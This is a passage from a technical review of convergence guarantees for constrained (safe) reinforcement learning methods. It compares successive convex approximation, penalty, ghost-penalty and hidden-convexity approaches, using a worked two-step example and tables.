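The largest first step allowed by the argument is proportional to v and inversely proportional to the number of updates before the surrogates become accurate. Nobody knows v for a neural network, and the proof doesn't bound the number of updates, so a developer can't check whether a first step is small enough. Liu, Lau and Kananian say that their algorithm converged in simulations without a small first step, and that a larger one may be preferable for speed.

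### The two-step example from six starts

With exact values, the cost surrogate built at p = 0 is 0.4 + 1.2p + τp². Its lowest value for p between 0 and 1 is 0.4, at p = 0. This exceeds the cost limit by 0.2, so the subproblem has no solution. The fallback then returns p = 0, and the update leaves the policy unchanged. Assumption 3 fails because p = 0 is an infeasible stationary point of the violation problem.

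The table gives the outcome for other starts, with τ = 1, exact returns and gradients, and no averaging.

| Starting p | Starting cost | First problem solved | First move | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | subproblem | down | 0.890 (safe) |
| 0.8 | 0.336 | subproblem | up | 0.890 (safe) |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | fallback | up | 0.890 (safe) |
| 0.375 | 0.625 | fallback | none | 0.375 (unsafe) |
| 0.3 | 0.616 | fallback | down | 0 (unsafe) |
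| 0 | 0.4 | fallback | none | 0 (unsafe) |

From p = 1, full steps lead to 0.905 and then 0.891, close to the KKT point. RCPO can move from the same start all the way to p = 0, but successive convex approximation includes the constraint in every subproblem. The cost in this example is a concave function of p, so the surrogate never underestimates it and every policy along the way is feasible.

The start at p = 0.5 reaches the KKT point although it is infeasible and Assumption 3 fails, so neither of the theorem's two alternative conditions is necessary. Yu and colleagues suggest training from several starting points if no feasible one is known. Once a run reaches a feasible policy, that policy can serve as the feasible start in the theorem. With p drawn uniformly at random, each run in the example has a 37.5% chance of getting stuck, and the chance that five runs all get stuck is less than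 1%. Restarts might help less with a large network, since most random starts could get stuck in the same place.

One conference reviewer of the paper by Yu and colleagues called Assumption 3 too strong, saying it practically guarantees that any method will solve the problem. This is roughly right about safety, since under this assumption, as under RCPO's, plain descent on the cost would be enough to find a safe policy. But that policy could have a low reward, whereas the theorem also establishes that the limit of their method is a KKT point.

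### The linear-quadratic experiment

Yu and colleagues tested the algorithm on a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard control problem in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and the control, and the costs are quadratic. The state had 15 dimensions and the control 8. The policy was a linear controller, an 8 × 15 matrix that started at zero. They chose the constraint so that both the starting controller and the unconstrained optimum violated it.

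In the plotted run, the controller became feasible after about 100 iterations, and the objective then generally improved. All 50 replicates reached a feasible controller. The method needed 604 policy updates on average to get within 0.02% of the minimum, compared with 5,464 for a Lagrangian method. Its standard deviation was 722, larger than its average, so some runs took far longer than others.

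This is good evidence of speed on a smooth problem of moderate size, but weak evidence about how the method handles infeasible stationary points, because the problem probably had none. Yu and colleagues cite an earlier proof that policy gradient training finds the global optimum of this regulator when there is no constraint. The constrained cost has the same quadratic form as the objective, so the same proof should apply to descent on that cost alone, which would end at a feasible controller. Assumption 3 would then hold, and the theorem would predict the success from an infeasible start. A harder test would use a neural network on a task known to have an infeasible stationary point.

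### Neural critics

Theorem 4 covers an algorithm that estimates returns and gradients from sampled episodes. Yu and colleagues also describe a version with a critic but give no separate proof. *Single-Loop Deep Actor-Critic for Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Provable Convergence* (Wang, Liu and Lin, 2023) proves a similar result for neural critics. Its algorithm keeps the quadratic surrogates, the fallback and the partial step, and limits the long-run average cost per time step.

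Many actor-critic methods retrain the critic until it is accurate before each policy update, which takes many interactions with the environment. The single-loop method updates the critic only once or a few times per policy update and reuses observations from earlier policies. Both shortcuts bias the gradient estimates, and much of the proof shows that this bias fades if the step sizes shrink at suitable rates. The theorem still requires a feasible start, a small first step and a Slater condition at the limit. It also assumes that the critic network can represent the value functions it must learn.

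According to Wang, Liu and Lin, training from an infeasible start converges either to an approximate KKT point or to the "undesired set", Liu, Lau and Kananian's term for the set of infeasible stationary points. When there are several constraints, the measure is the largest violation. Assumption 3 amounts to assuming that this set is empty.

**Critic width.** Even from a feasible start, the limit satisfies the KKT conditions only up to an error that depends on m, the number of units in each layer of the critic. The error is at most a constant times

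m^(−1/6) √(log m)

and the same bound applies to the constraint violation. Wang, Liu and Lin used a width of 128, for which the expression equals 0.98. At a width of one million it is still 0.37, and reducing it to a tenth of its value at 128 would take a width of about 14 billion. The constant is unknown, so 0.98 is not itself a bound on the violation. In their robot navigation task, though, the cost limit was 0.025, so the constant would have to be tiny for the theorem to say anything useful about safety at that width.

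**Step sizes.** The method has four step sizes, for the averaged estimates, the policy, the critic and a slower copy of the critic. If they shrink as t^(−κ₁), t^(−κ₂), t^(−κ₃) and t^(−κ₄), the conditions for convergence include

2κ₂ − 1 > κ₁ > 0.43 > κ₄ > 0

κ₁ + 0.5κ₄ − 0.5κ₃ > 1

Exponents that satisfy all the conditions make the policy move very slowly. With a typical choice of κ₂ = 0.96, the policy's step after a million updates is about 36 times smaller than with the exponent of 0.7 that Wang, Liu and Lin used in one experiment.

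They acknowledge that their experiments relax the conditions on step sizes, critic width and the number of stored observations, and stress that the conditions are sufficient rather than necessary. They describe the change to the step sizes as slight, but it affects all three experiments:

| Experiment | κ₁ | κ₂ | κ₄ | 2κ₂ − 1 (must exceed κ₁) | κ₁ + 0.5κ₄ − 0.5κ₃ (must exceed 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
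| Wireless power control | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.75 |
| Robot navigation | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Linear-quadratic regulator | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.27 | 0.6 | 0.735 |

The critic used a fixed step size of 0.001 (κ₃ = 0), although the theorem requires this step size to shrink to zero. The algorithm also draws its first policy at random, without ensuring that it is feasible.

Averaged over ten random seeds, the method still met the delay limits in the wireless task with less power than two standard safe reinforcement learning algorithms. In robot navigation it met the cost limit with a higher reward than the Lagrangian version of PPO. The surrogates and the explicit constraint in each subproblem may well explain these advantages. Wang, Liu and Lin attribute them to the guarantee of convergence to a KKT point, but that can't be the explanation, since the experiments didn't meet the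 guarantee's conditions.

### Later work and the search for a safe start

Newer papers have extended the method without removing the start condition. *Context-aware Constrained Reinforcement Learning Based Energy-Efficient Power Scheduling* (2025) uses the same quadratic surrogates and subproblem for a wireless scheduling task. In *Fused Constrained Policy Reuse Optimization for Wireless Resource Allocation*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) combine a new policy with older ones, such as hand-written rules and policies from related tasks. The system picks one of these policies at random at each time step, and training adjusts both the new policy and the probability of picking each one. Liu, Zhou and Wang claim almost-sure convergence to a KKT point in the abstract, but their theorem still assumes a feasible start, and they acknowledge in a remark after it that training from an infeasible start may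 get trapped near an undesired stationary point.

Reusing old policies could make the condition easier to meet. If one of the hand-written rules is known to be safe, training could begin with all the probability on that rule. But the algorithm starts with equal probabilities, which can be dangerous even when a safe rule is available. In the two-step example, always taking action 1 has a cost of 0 and always taking action 0 has a cost of 0.4. Choosing between these policies at random at each step gives p = 0.5 and a cost of 0.6, which is worse than either.

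A developer without a known safe policy can first train only to reduce constraint violations, then switch to the full problem once the policy is feasible. This first phase can end at an infeasible stationary point. *Beyond Relaxation and Newton-Raphson* acknowledges this for electricity grids, though in its tests the method almost always found a feasible point.

Checking that a start is feasible also takes data. In the two-step example, the policy p = 0.9 has an expected cost of 0.184, just inside the limit of 0.2, but the cost of a single episode has a standard deviation of 0.38. Reducing the standard error to half the gap between the expected cost and the limit would take about 2,300 episodes. A policy with a wide safety margin, such as one that keeps a robot standing still, is much easier to confirm as feasible.

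## First-order methods without constraint qualifications

For successive convex approximation, the proof that the limit is a KKT point needs a constraint qualification at that limit, and the limit is unknown before training. *First-Order Methods for Nonsmooth Nonconvex Functional Constrained Optimization* (Jia and Grimmer, 2022) analyzes a method that does not require one. The method starts from a feasible point and uses only function values and gradients, or subgradients where a function has a kink. It ends near a KKT point if a qualification holds. Otherwise it ends near a Fritz John point, which is also feasible but can have a much lower reward.

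### Fritz John points and the Mangasarian-Fromovitz qualification

With one constraint and unbounded parameters, a feasible θ is a Fritz John point if there are two nonnegative weights, γ₀ and γ₁, that add up to 1 and satisfy

γ₀∇J_R(θ) = γ₁∇J_C(θ)

γ₁(J_C(θ) − d) = 0

Every local optimum is a Fritz John point, even without a constraint qualification. The Fritz John conditions put a multiplier γ₀ on the reward and γ₁ on the cost. If γ₀ is positive, dividing by it gives the KKT conditions with λ = γ₁/γ₀. If γ₀ is zero, the reward drops out, and the conditions require only that the cost equals the threshold and has a zero gradient.

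The Mangasarian-Fromovitz constraint qualification (MFCQ) holds at a feasible point if some direction reduces every active constraint to first order. For a single smooth constraint and unbounded parameters, this means the cost gradient is nonzero wherever the cost equals the threshold. The first equation then rules out γ₀ = 0, so every Fritz John point is a KKT point. A point where MFCQ fails can still be a KKT point.

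### How the method stays feasible

Each update of Jia and Grimmer's method approximately solves

minimise −J_R(θ) + (ρ/2)‖θ − θ_k‖²

subject to J_C(θ) − d + (ρ/2)‖θ − θ_k‖² ≤ 0

The constant ρ must be large enough to make both functions convex. In the two-step example, the second derivative of the cost is −3.2, so any ρ above 3.2 works.

The quadratic term in the constraint also creates a safety margin. If the new policy is at distance s from θ_k, its cost must be at least ρs²/2 below the threshold. The solver may violate the subproblem's constraint by a small τ, but the margin covers this error unless the step is very short. Jia and Grimmer choose τ so that every policy is guaranteed to be feasible until the method is close to a stationary point, but not after that.

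With ρ = 4 and the subproblems solved exactly, the iterates in the two-step example move from p = 1 to 0.902 and then to 0.891, close to the KKT point. The first step leaves the cost at 0.181, which is 0.019 below the threshold. If the method starts at p = 0, the first subproblem has no solution, as with successive convex approximation.

An inner loop solves each subproblem with a switching subgradient method, which steps to reduce the constraint function when that function exceeds τ and the objective otherwise. It returns a weighted average of the points that met the constraint up to τ. Because the subproblem is convex, the average also meets the constraint up to τ. In a nonconvex problem, averaging parameters could ruin a policy.

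To reach tolerance ε, the method needs at most on the order of 1/ε² updates, each with on the order of 1/ε² inner steps, so the total number of inner steps is at most on the order of 1/ε⁴. According to Jia and Grimmer, an earlier method by Boob, Deng and Lan needs on the order of 1/ε⁶ steps if it has to stay feasible, because it must solve each subproblem more accurately.

The same 1/ε⁴ rate applies to both parts of the result. Theorem 3.2 gives a feasible point within ε of an approximate Fritz John point and needs no constraint qualification. Theorem 3.3 gives a feasible point within ε of an approximate KKT point, but assumes a strengthened MFCQ in every subproblem, meaning that wherever the constraint is active, some direction reduces it at a rate of at least σ > 0. This assumption bounds each subproblem's multiplier by a constant B proportional to 1/σ. The number of steps grows with (1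 + B)³, so the guarantee requires very many steps when σ is small.

Both theorems assume exact values of the cost and its subgradients, so the feasibility guarantee doesn't directly apply when costs are estimated from sampled episodes.

### Why the two approximate conditions differ

In Jia and Grimmer's definitions, an approximate point must still be exactly feasible. The tolerance applies to the balance of gradients, which may be off by ε, and to complementary slackness, which may be off by ε². A small problem shows how far apart the two conditions can be:

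maximise x subject to x² ≤ d

The best solution is x = √d. Stationarity requires 1 = 2λx, so λ = 1/(2√d).

| Threshold d | Best x | Multiplier λ | Fritz John weight on reward, γ₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.167 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 50 | 0.020 |
| 0 | 0 | none | 0 |

At d = 0, the only feasible point is x = 0, where the cost gradient is 0 and the reward gradient is 1. No multiplier times 0 equals 1, so the optimal solution isn't a KKT point.

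The problem also occurs when d is small but positive. If d = 0.0001, then at x = 0 the weights γ₀ = 0 and γ₁ = 1 give a weighted gradient of 0 and a slackness term of 0.0001, so x = 0 is an approximate Fritz John point for ε = 0.01. It is an approximate KKT point only for ε of 1 or more. A method that stops there satisfies the constraint but earns no reward, although x = 0.01 is also feasible.

### Zero-tolerance thresholds

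Most costs in safe reinforcement learning are nonnegative, such as counts of falls or collisions. If a designer allows none by setting d = 0, every feasible policy minimises the cost. The cost gradient is therefore zero at any feasible policy in the interior of the parameter range. MFCQ fails there, and the policy is a Fritz John point however little reward it earns. Theorem 3.2 still holds, but the starting policy already satisfies its conclusion.

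Jia and Grimmer's method can't improve such a policy. With d = 0, the subproblem requires the cost plus (ρ/2)‖θ − θ_k‖² to be at most zero, and only θ_k satisfies this. The solver's tolerance τ allows a tiny move, which may raise the cost above zero.

The way the designer writes the constraint sometimes causes the failure. Suppose a vehicle should drive as fast as possible without exceeding a speed of 1, and the designer encodes this as max(0, speed − 1)² ≤ 0. A vehicle starting at speed 0.5 stays there, because every speed up to 1 has zero cost and zero gradient. If the designer instead writes the limit as speed ≤ 1, it has a multiplier of 1 and the method can reach it. But a CMDP constraint limits a sum over time and an average over episodes, so with a signed cost like this one, very slow driving at one moment could offset speeding at another.

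In the two-step example with d = 0, the only feasible policy is p = 1, at the edge of the range. MFCQ fails there because reducing the cost would require p above 1, but the KKT conditions hold for every λ of at least 0.5, with a multiplier on the bound p ≤ 1 balancing the remaining gradient. If p is a sigmoid of θ, however, no finite θ gives p = 1, so the policy class has no feasible policy. Training can bring the cost arbitrarily close to zero (about 0.001 at θ = 7.6) but can't reach it.

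Primal-dual methods have a related difficulty. In the problem with x² ≤ d, the best response to a multiplier λ is x = 1/(2λ) whenever the constraint isn't yet met, and its cost is 1/(4λ²). At d = 0, this cost violates the constraint for every finite λ. If the policy converges before each update to λ, a constant step size makes λ grow roughly as the cube root of the number of updates while the cost slowly approaches zero. In a training log, this looks different from an infeasible local minimum, where λ grows but the cost stays flat. A cap on λ stops the cost from falling further. With a cap of 10, the cost ends at 0.0025, 25 times a threshold of 0.0001.

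### When an unsafe point counts as a solution

Jia and Grimmer avoid infeasible stationary points by starting from a feasible point. Facchinei, Kungurtsev and colleagues (2017), in *Ghost penalties in nonconvex constrained optimization*, allow any starting point and don't assume that a feasible point exists. They therefore count KKT points, Fritz John points and external stationary points (their name for infeasible stationary points) as "stationary".

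The ghost-penalty algorithm solves a convex approximation at each update, like successive convex approximation, but it needs no separate fallback problem. It first uses a convex model of the constraints to compute how far a short step could reduce the largest violation. It then relaxes the subproblem's constraints to a level between the current violation and the lowest one the model predicts such a step could reach, so some step always satisfies them. If no short step would help, the relaxed level equals the current violation, and the method has found an external stationary point. The penalty is called a "ghost" because it appears only in the convergence proof, where a weighted sum of objective and violation measures progress.

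Facchinei and colleagues extend MFCQ to infeasible points to guarantee a KKT point. At such a point, the extended condition requires a direction that reduces the largest constraint violation to first order. If the iterates stay bounded, at least one limit point is stationary in the broad sense, and it is a KKT point if the extended condition holds there.

A follow-up by Facchinei, Kungurtsev and colleagues (2020), *Diminishing Stepsize Methods for Nonconvex Composite Problems via Ghost Penalties*, adds equality constraints and a convex set that must contain the parameters. That version covers the two-step example, including its bounds on p. At the threshold of 0.2, ordinary MFCQ holds at every feasible policy, but the extended condition fails at the two infeasible stationary points, p = 0 and p = 0.375, so the theorem does not rule out a run ending at either.

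### Penalty methods that rule out unsafe points

Penalty methods add a penalty for constraint violations to the objective, then minimise the sum without constraints. Their feasibility guarantees usually depend on a condition at infeasible points similar to the extended MFCQ.

Mohammadi (2022), in *Penality Methods to Compute Stationary Solutions in Constrained Optimization Problems*, gives a clear version for the exact penalty, which adds a weight w times the violation to the objective. If some unit step from an infeasible point reduces the violation at a rate of at least s, and the objective changes at a rate of at most ℓ, then that point can't be stationary for the penalised problem when w exceeds ℓ/s. For x² ≤ d with d > 0, violating points have a slope above 2√d, so w must exceed 1/(2√d). This threshold equals the multiplier from the table and goes to infinity as d goes to zero.

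Jastrzębski and Pytlak (2026), in *Exact Penalty Method for Variationally Coherent Stochastic Programming Problems*, warn that without a constraint qualification, the penalty may create local minima outside the feasible region or require an infinite weight. Both problems occur in the small examples here. In the two-step example, p = 0 is a local minimum for every weight, for the same reason that no multiplier moves RCPO away from it. In the problem with x² ≤ 0, no finite weight gives a feasible solution.

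However, no problem with an inequality constraint can satisfy their own condition as written. It requires, at every permitted point, a direction in which all the inequality constraints strictly decrease. But they also assume that the permitted set is convex and compact, so each constraint function has a minimum on it, and no permitted direction decreases the function at that minimum. The condition makes sense if it applies only to active or violated constraints.

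Li and colleagues instead use a quadratic penalty, which adds (β/2) times the squared violation to the objective. They assume a lower bound δ on the gradient, which rules out infeasible stationary points. They cite five earlier papers that make the same assumption, one of which also analyses an augmented Lagrangian method, where the objective includes both a multiplier term and a quadratic penalty.

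Mohammadi points out another weakness of the quadratic penalty: its stationary points stay infeasible for every finite weight unless the objective's gradient vanishes. In the two-step example, the stationary point near p = 0.890 has a cost of about 0.266 with β = 10 and 0.206 with β = 100. The violation shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/β, so a developer can compensate by setting the threshold a little lower than the real limit.

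Wang and colleagues guarantee either a solution or an infeasible stationary point. Their method reduces the weight on the objective when it makes too little progress on feasibility. If the weight settles above zero and the constraint violation goes to zero, the limits are KKT points. If the weight goes to zero, they show that the limits are either all infeasible stationary points or all feasible points where a qualification fails. Measuring the constraint violation distinguishes these two cases.

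### Do qualifications hold for almost every threshold?

One argument for KKT guarantees is that constraint qualifications rarely fail. By Sard's theorem, the values that a sufficiently smooth function takes at points with zero gradient form a set of measure zero. So if the threshold is drawn at random from a continuous range, then with probability one the cost gradient is nonzero at every policy whose cost equals the threshold. The same argument shows that with several constraints, the gradients of the active constraints are linearly independent for almost every choice of thresholds, which implies MFCQ.

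MFCQ fails only at exceptional thresholds, but designers don't choose thresholds at random. If the cost is nonnegative and some policy in the interior of the parameter range achieves zero cost, then zero is one of those exceptional thresholds. Zero is also the natural choice for anyone who wants no accidents.

Jia and Grimmer give an example with other exceptional values. Their constraint limits a penalty function used to find solutions with few nonzero entries, and MFCQ can fail when the limit is a multiple of three. They solved 30 random problems with limits between 60 and 120. Multipliers diverged near some of the exceptional values, but even at multiples of three this happened in only about 5 to 10 per cent of runs. Multipliers can stay bounded at an exceptional value because a run may end at a point where MFCQ holds.

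Moving the threshold slightly away from a bad value restores the qualification, but the smaller the move, the larger the bounds on the number of steps. For the constraint x² ≤ d, the σ in Jia and Grimmer's theorem and the δ in Li and colleagues' assumption both equal 2√d, so reducing d from 0.01 to 0.0001 makes each of them ten times smaller. The step bounds depend on the cubes of 1/σ and 1/δ, so they grow about a thousandfold.

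The reply has a more serious gap for safety, because it covers only points whose cost equals the threshold. The two-step example shows the difference:

| Threshold d | Feasible policies | Where MFCQ fails | Infeasible local minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | p = 1 | p = 1 | p = 0 |
| 0.1 | p ≥ 0.948 | nowhere | p = 0 |
| 0.2 | p ≥ 0.890 | nowhere | p = 0 |
| 0.4 | p = 0 and p ≥ 0.75 | p = 0 | none |
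| 0.5 | p ≤ 0.095 and p ≥ 0.655 | nowhere | none |
| 0.625 | all | p = 0.375 | none |

MFCQ fails only at the thresholds d = 0, 0.4 and 0.625, but p = 0 is an infeasible local minimum for every threshold below 0.4. If a designer drew d at random between 0 and 0.4, then with probability one the problem would satisfy MFCQ and still have this infeasible local minimum.

Changing d only adds a constant to J_C − d, so it does not move the local minima of the cost. A small change can remove a degenerate feasible point, but a local minimum well above the threshold stays infeasible. In the two-step example, the designer would have to double the threshold from 0.2 to 0.4 to make p = 0 feasible.

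### How hard it is to find a feasible point

No efficient method is likely to avoid infeasible stationary points in general. Facchinei and colleagues note that finding a feasible point essentially means finding a global minimum of the violation, which is generally nonconvex. A standard kind of construction shows how hard this can be. Take positive whole numbers a₁, …, a_n and the cost

C(x) = Σ(x_i² − 1)² + (a₁x₁ + … + a_nx_n)²

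with a threshold of zero. A feasible x must have every x_i equal to 1 or −1, and the signed sum must be zero. Finding one therefore splits the numbers into two groups with equal totals. Deciding whether such a split exists is NP-complete, so an efficient method for finding a feasible point whenever one exists would solve every problem in NP efficiently. This cost doesn't come from a CMDP, although the cost in the two-step example is a polynomial too. Some policy problems escape the difficulty through a hidden convex structure, which can give global solutions even without a constraint qualification.

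The convergence rates don't contradict this hardness, because none of the theorems promises a feasible point from an arbitrary start without further conditions:

| Result | Main condition | Where the method ends | Bound grows as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and Grimmer | feasible start | near an approximate Fritz John point | 1/ε⁴ |
| Jia and Grimmer | feasible start, strengthened MFCQ in subproblems | near an approximate KKT point | 1/ε⁴ |
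| Facchinei and colleagues (2017) | extended MFCQ at every iterate | approximate KKT point | 1/ε² |
| Facchinei and colleagues (2017) | no qualification | approximate KKT, Fritz John or infeasible stationary point | 1/ε⁴ |
| Facchinei and colleagues (2017) | feasible start, step size tied to ε | as above | 1/ε³ |
| Li and colleagues | gradient bound δ at violating points | approximate KKT point, on average | 1/(ε⁷δ³) |

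The exponents aren't directly comparable. Jia and Grimmer count subgradient evaluations for functions that may have kinks. Facchinei and colleagues assume smooth functions and count updates, each of which solves two convex problems. Li and colleagues count updates that use noisy gradients.

When Facchinei and colleagues' method starts from a feasible point, it is faster, and the penalty function in their proof decreases at every update until the method stops. The violation therefore stays below a multiple of ε for the whole run, so with a small enough ε the method can't reach an infeasible stationary point like p = 0.

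Their analysis also shows that a convergence proof can guarantee very little about training time. Step sizes proportional to 1/k satisfy the usual conditions for convergence, including those for RCPO. With these step sizes, even under the extended MFCQ, the bound on the number of updates grows as e^(c/ε²), where c depends on the problem. If c is 1 and ε is 0.1, the bound is about 10⁴³ updates. A small enough constant step size reduces the bound to a multiple of 1/ε², but proving that a step size is small enough requires constants of the problem that are rarely known for a neural network.

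## Hidden convexity: when gradient methods reach a global solution

Finding a feasible point of a nonconvex problem is NP-hard in general, but CMDPs have additional structure. If a CMDP has finitely many states and the policy has separate action probabilities for each state, the problem can be rewritten as a linear programme. Gradient methods can then reach the best feasible policy, provided training visits every state often enough.

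### The linear programme behind a CMDP

As a formula, a policy's occupancy measure u (its discounted frequency of visits to each state-action pair) is

u(s, a) = Σ γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a)

Every visit to a pair earns r(s, a) and costs c(s, a), so both returns are linear in u:

J_R = Σ u(s, a) r(s, a)

J_C = Σ u(s, a) c(s, a)

The possible occupancy measures also form a simple set. No entry is negative, and for each state the visits must equal the probability of starting there plus the discounted arrivals from other visits. These conditions are linear, so the best feasible u solves a linear programme. Ying, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Policy-based Primal-Dual Methods for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, recover the policy from u by dividing each pair's frequency by the total for its state:

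π(a|s) = u(s, a) / Σ u(s, a′)

A linear programming solver could find u without any policy gradients, but it needs the transition probabilities and one variable for every state-action pair. *Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Constraint Violations* (Agarwal, Bai and Aggarwal, 2021) uses this approach for small problems. Its algorithm estimates the transition probabilities from experience and repeatedly solves for a new policy, with a safety margin that shrinks as the estimates improve. The approach quickly becomes impractical for robots, because ten joint angles, each rounded to one of ten values, already give ten billion states. Most training therefore adjusts the policy by gradient steps, which control the occupancy measure only implicitly, as *Stochastic Optimization under Hidden Convexity* (2024) points out.

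### The two-step example with memory

In the two-step example so far, the policy couldn't see its first action when it chose the second. Suppose now that it can. It has three probabilities of taking action 1: q at the first step, p₀ after a first action of 0, and p₁ after a first action of 1. The returns become

J_C = (1 − q)(0.4 + 0.6p₀) + q(1 − p₁)

J_R = (1 − q)(1 − 0.5p₀) + 0.5q(1 − p₁)

These are still nonconvex, because they contain products of probabilities. In terms of the occupancy measure they are linear. Write u₀₁ for the probability of taking action 0 and then action 1, and similarly for the other pairs. Then

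J_C = 0.4u₀₀ + u₀₁ + u₁₀

J_R = u₀₀ + 0.5u₀₁ + 0.5u₁₀

with four nonnegative numbers that add up to 1. For every pair of actions, the reward is at most 2.5 times the cost. No policy with a cost of 0.2 can therefore earn more than 0.5. Tossing a fair coin for the first action and then repeating it (q = 0.5, p₀ = 0, p₁ = 1) achieves exactly that, with u₀₀ = u₁₁ = 0.5. Without memory, the best feasible reward was 0.110. Half of these episodes still cost 0.4.

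The linear form also explains the trap at p = 0 in the original example. A policy without memory has u₀₀ = (1 − p)² and u₁₁ = p², so its possible occupancy measures lie on a curve. The point halfway between "always 0" and "always 1" isn't on the curve, and the cost rises as high as 0.625 as the policy moves between them along it. With memory, the policy can move in a straight line between the same two occupancy measures. Setting p₀ = 0 and p₁ = 1 and raising q from 0 to 1 lowers the cost steadily from 0.4 to 0.

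### Gradient dominance and state coverage

A function satisfies gradient dominance if its distance from the global optimum is at most a constant times the improvement available to first order. Every stationary point is then a global optimum. Agarwal and colleagues prove this for policies with separate probabilities for each state. Applied to cost, their inequality reads

J_C(π) − min J_C ≤ K · G(π)

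Here G(π) is the largest first-order reduction in cost from moving towards another policy. If a feasible policy exists, the minimum cost is at or below the threshold. So if K is finite, any policy whose cost exceeds the threshold has G(π) > 0, and no infeasible policy is stationary.

K depends on how well the current policy covers the states that the safest policy visits. The gap in cost between the two policies is a sum over states of the improvement available in each, weighted by how often the safest policy visits it. The gradient weights the same improvements by how often the current policy visits each state. K is the largest ratio, over all states, of the safest policy's visit frequency to the current policy's, so it is infinite if the safest policy visits a state that the current policy never reaches. If training episodes start with positive probability in every state that the safest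 policy visits, K is finite.

On long tasks, K can be finite but enormous. If a policy reaches some state only after 20 correct moves in a row, and makes each with probability 1/4, it reaches that state about once in a trillion episodes. The gradient for its choices in that state is correspondingly small.

In the two-step example, the derivative of cost with respect to p₁ is −q. A policy that never takes action 1 first has q = 0, so its choice after action 1 receives no gradient. If p₀ is also 0, the derivative of cost with respect to q is 0.6 − p₁. When p₁ is below 0.6, any increase in q raises the cost, so the policy is at an infeasible local minimum with a cost of 0.4. The class contains a safe policy, but finding it requires changing p₁, which only affects what the policy does after an action it never takes.

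Policies with a positive q can also end up there. When p₀ = 0 and training reduces only cost in small steps, q² − (p₁ − 0.6)² stays constant. If p₁ starts below 0.6, training escapes only if q starts above 0.6 minus the starting p₁. For example, q must start above 0.1 when p₁ starts at 0.5, and above 0.6 when p₁ starts at 0.

A primal-dual method such as RCPO follows mainly reward while the multiplier is small, which lowers both q and p₁. The outcome then depends on where p₁ stands when q reaches 0:

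| Start (with p₀ = 0) | p₁ when q reaches 0 | What a growing multiplier does |
|---|---|---|
| q = 1, p₁ = 1 | 0.73 | raises q again once λ exceeds about 6.6 |
| q = 0.5, p₁ = 0.5 | 0.41 | nothing, however large λ becomes |

Changing where episodes start removes the local minimum. Suppose 10% of training episodes begin at the second step, as if the first action had been 1. The derivative of the training cost with respect to p₁ is then −0.9q − 0.1, which is negative even at q = 0. Descent on cost therefore raises p₁ to 1, and also raises q once p₁ passes 0.6.

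Changing the starting states also changes the constraint. If training maximises reward with average cost capped at 0.2 on the modified episodes, the resulting policy has an average cost of 0.222 on ordinary ones, because the extra episodes have zero cost and lower the average. Lowering the training threshold to 0.18 corrects this. Since costs are nonnegative and 90% of the episodes are ordinary, an average of 0.18 over all episodes guarantees an average of at most 0.2 over the ordinary ones. The modified starts are easy to arrange in a simulator but harder on a physical robot, which would have to begin some episodes in a dangerous state.

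### From gradient dominance to hidden convexity

Gradient dominance of cost gets training to a feasible policy, but it doesn't establish whether training can then find the best one. *Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Zhang, Koppel and colleagues, 2020) proves that in an unconstrained problem, every stationary point is a global optimum if the objective is concave in the occupancy measure and the map from parameters to occupancy measures is one-to-one, with a well-behaved inverse. For policies with separate probabilities in each state, the map has these properties if every state has a positive starting probability.

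Fatkhullin, He and colleagues (2025), in *Global Solutions to Non-Convex Functional Constrained Problems with Hidden Convexity*, extend the idea to constraints. They call a problem hidden convex if a single map Φ, applied to the variables, turns both the objective and the constraint into convex functions on a convex set. Φ must be invertible, and there must be a constant m > 0 such that any two points x and y satisfy

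‖Φ(x) − Φ(y)‖ ≥ m‖x − y‖

In a CMDP, x is the policy and Φ(x) is its occupancy measure. The inequality requires noticeably different policies to have noticeably different occupancy measures. The algorithm never has to compute Φ or its inverse, because only the proof uses them.

The proof rests on a path between policies. Start at a policy π, choose a target policy π*, and let π_α be the policy whose occupancy measure is a fraction α of the way from that of π to that of π*. Convexity gives

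J_C(π_α) ≤ (1 − α)J_C(π) + αJ_C(π*)

and the same inequality for the negative of reward. The invertibility condition adds that π_α lies within αD/m of π, where D is the largest distance between two occupancy measures. A small α therefore means a small change in the policy.

If π violates the constraint by v and π* is feasible, moving along this path removes at least a fraction α of the violation over a distance of at most αD/m. The cost therefore falls at a rate of at least mv/D, so π can't be an infeasible stationary point. Li and colleagues had to assume a lower bound on this slope. Here the bound follows from hidden convexity, but it shrinks along with the violation.

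The same argument applies to reward. Fatkhullin and colleagues show that every KKT point is a global solution wherever Φ is differentiable, which rules out the performance failure as well as the safety failure.

### Why reward and cost need the same map

Fatkhullin and colleagues prove that the constrained problem becomes NP-hard when the reward objective and the cost constraint need different maps to become convex. Their proof encodes integer programming. The objective favours values of a variable z near 1, and the constraint requires z to equal cos(2πy), which is 1 only when y is a whole number.

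In that construction, the objective and the constraint each satisfy gradient dominance, so either function alone would be easy to optimise, and a feasible point would be easy to find. Finding the best feasible point is harder because a local search can stop at a suboptimal point where any small step that improves the objective would violate the constraint.

A standard CMDP passes this test because reward and cost are linear in the same occupancy measure. A developer who changes the starting states can accidentally lose this property by measuring reward on the modified episodes and cost on the ordinary ones. Reward and cost would then depend on different occupancy measures, and the theorem would no longer apply.

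### The shifted proximal-point method

At each update, the main algorithm of Fatkhullin and colleagues solves almost the same subproblem as Jia and Grimmer's. The objective is again reward minus a penalty for moving away from the current policy π_k, but the constraint now has a small allowance τ on the right-hand side instead of zero:

J_C(π) − d + (ρ/2)‖π − π_k‖² ≤ τ

This small shift is what removes the need for a constraint qualification.

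Solvers for such subproblems work reliably if some policy satisfies the constraint with room to spare, and Fatkhullin and colleagues construct one. Suppose the current policy π_k exceeds the threshold by at most τ, and let π* be the best feasible policy. Along the path from π_k to π*, the violation is at most (1 − α)τ, and the distance term is at most ρα²D²/(2m²). Subtracting the allowance τ leaves

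−ατ + ρα²D²/(2m²)

The gain is proportional to α and the penalty to α², so the gain exceeds the penalty when α is small. For α up to m²τ/(ρD²), the policy π_α satisfies the constraint with a margin of at least ατ/2. The proof only requires that π_α exists, so the algorithm doesn't have to compute it.

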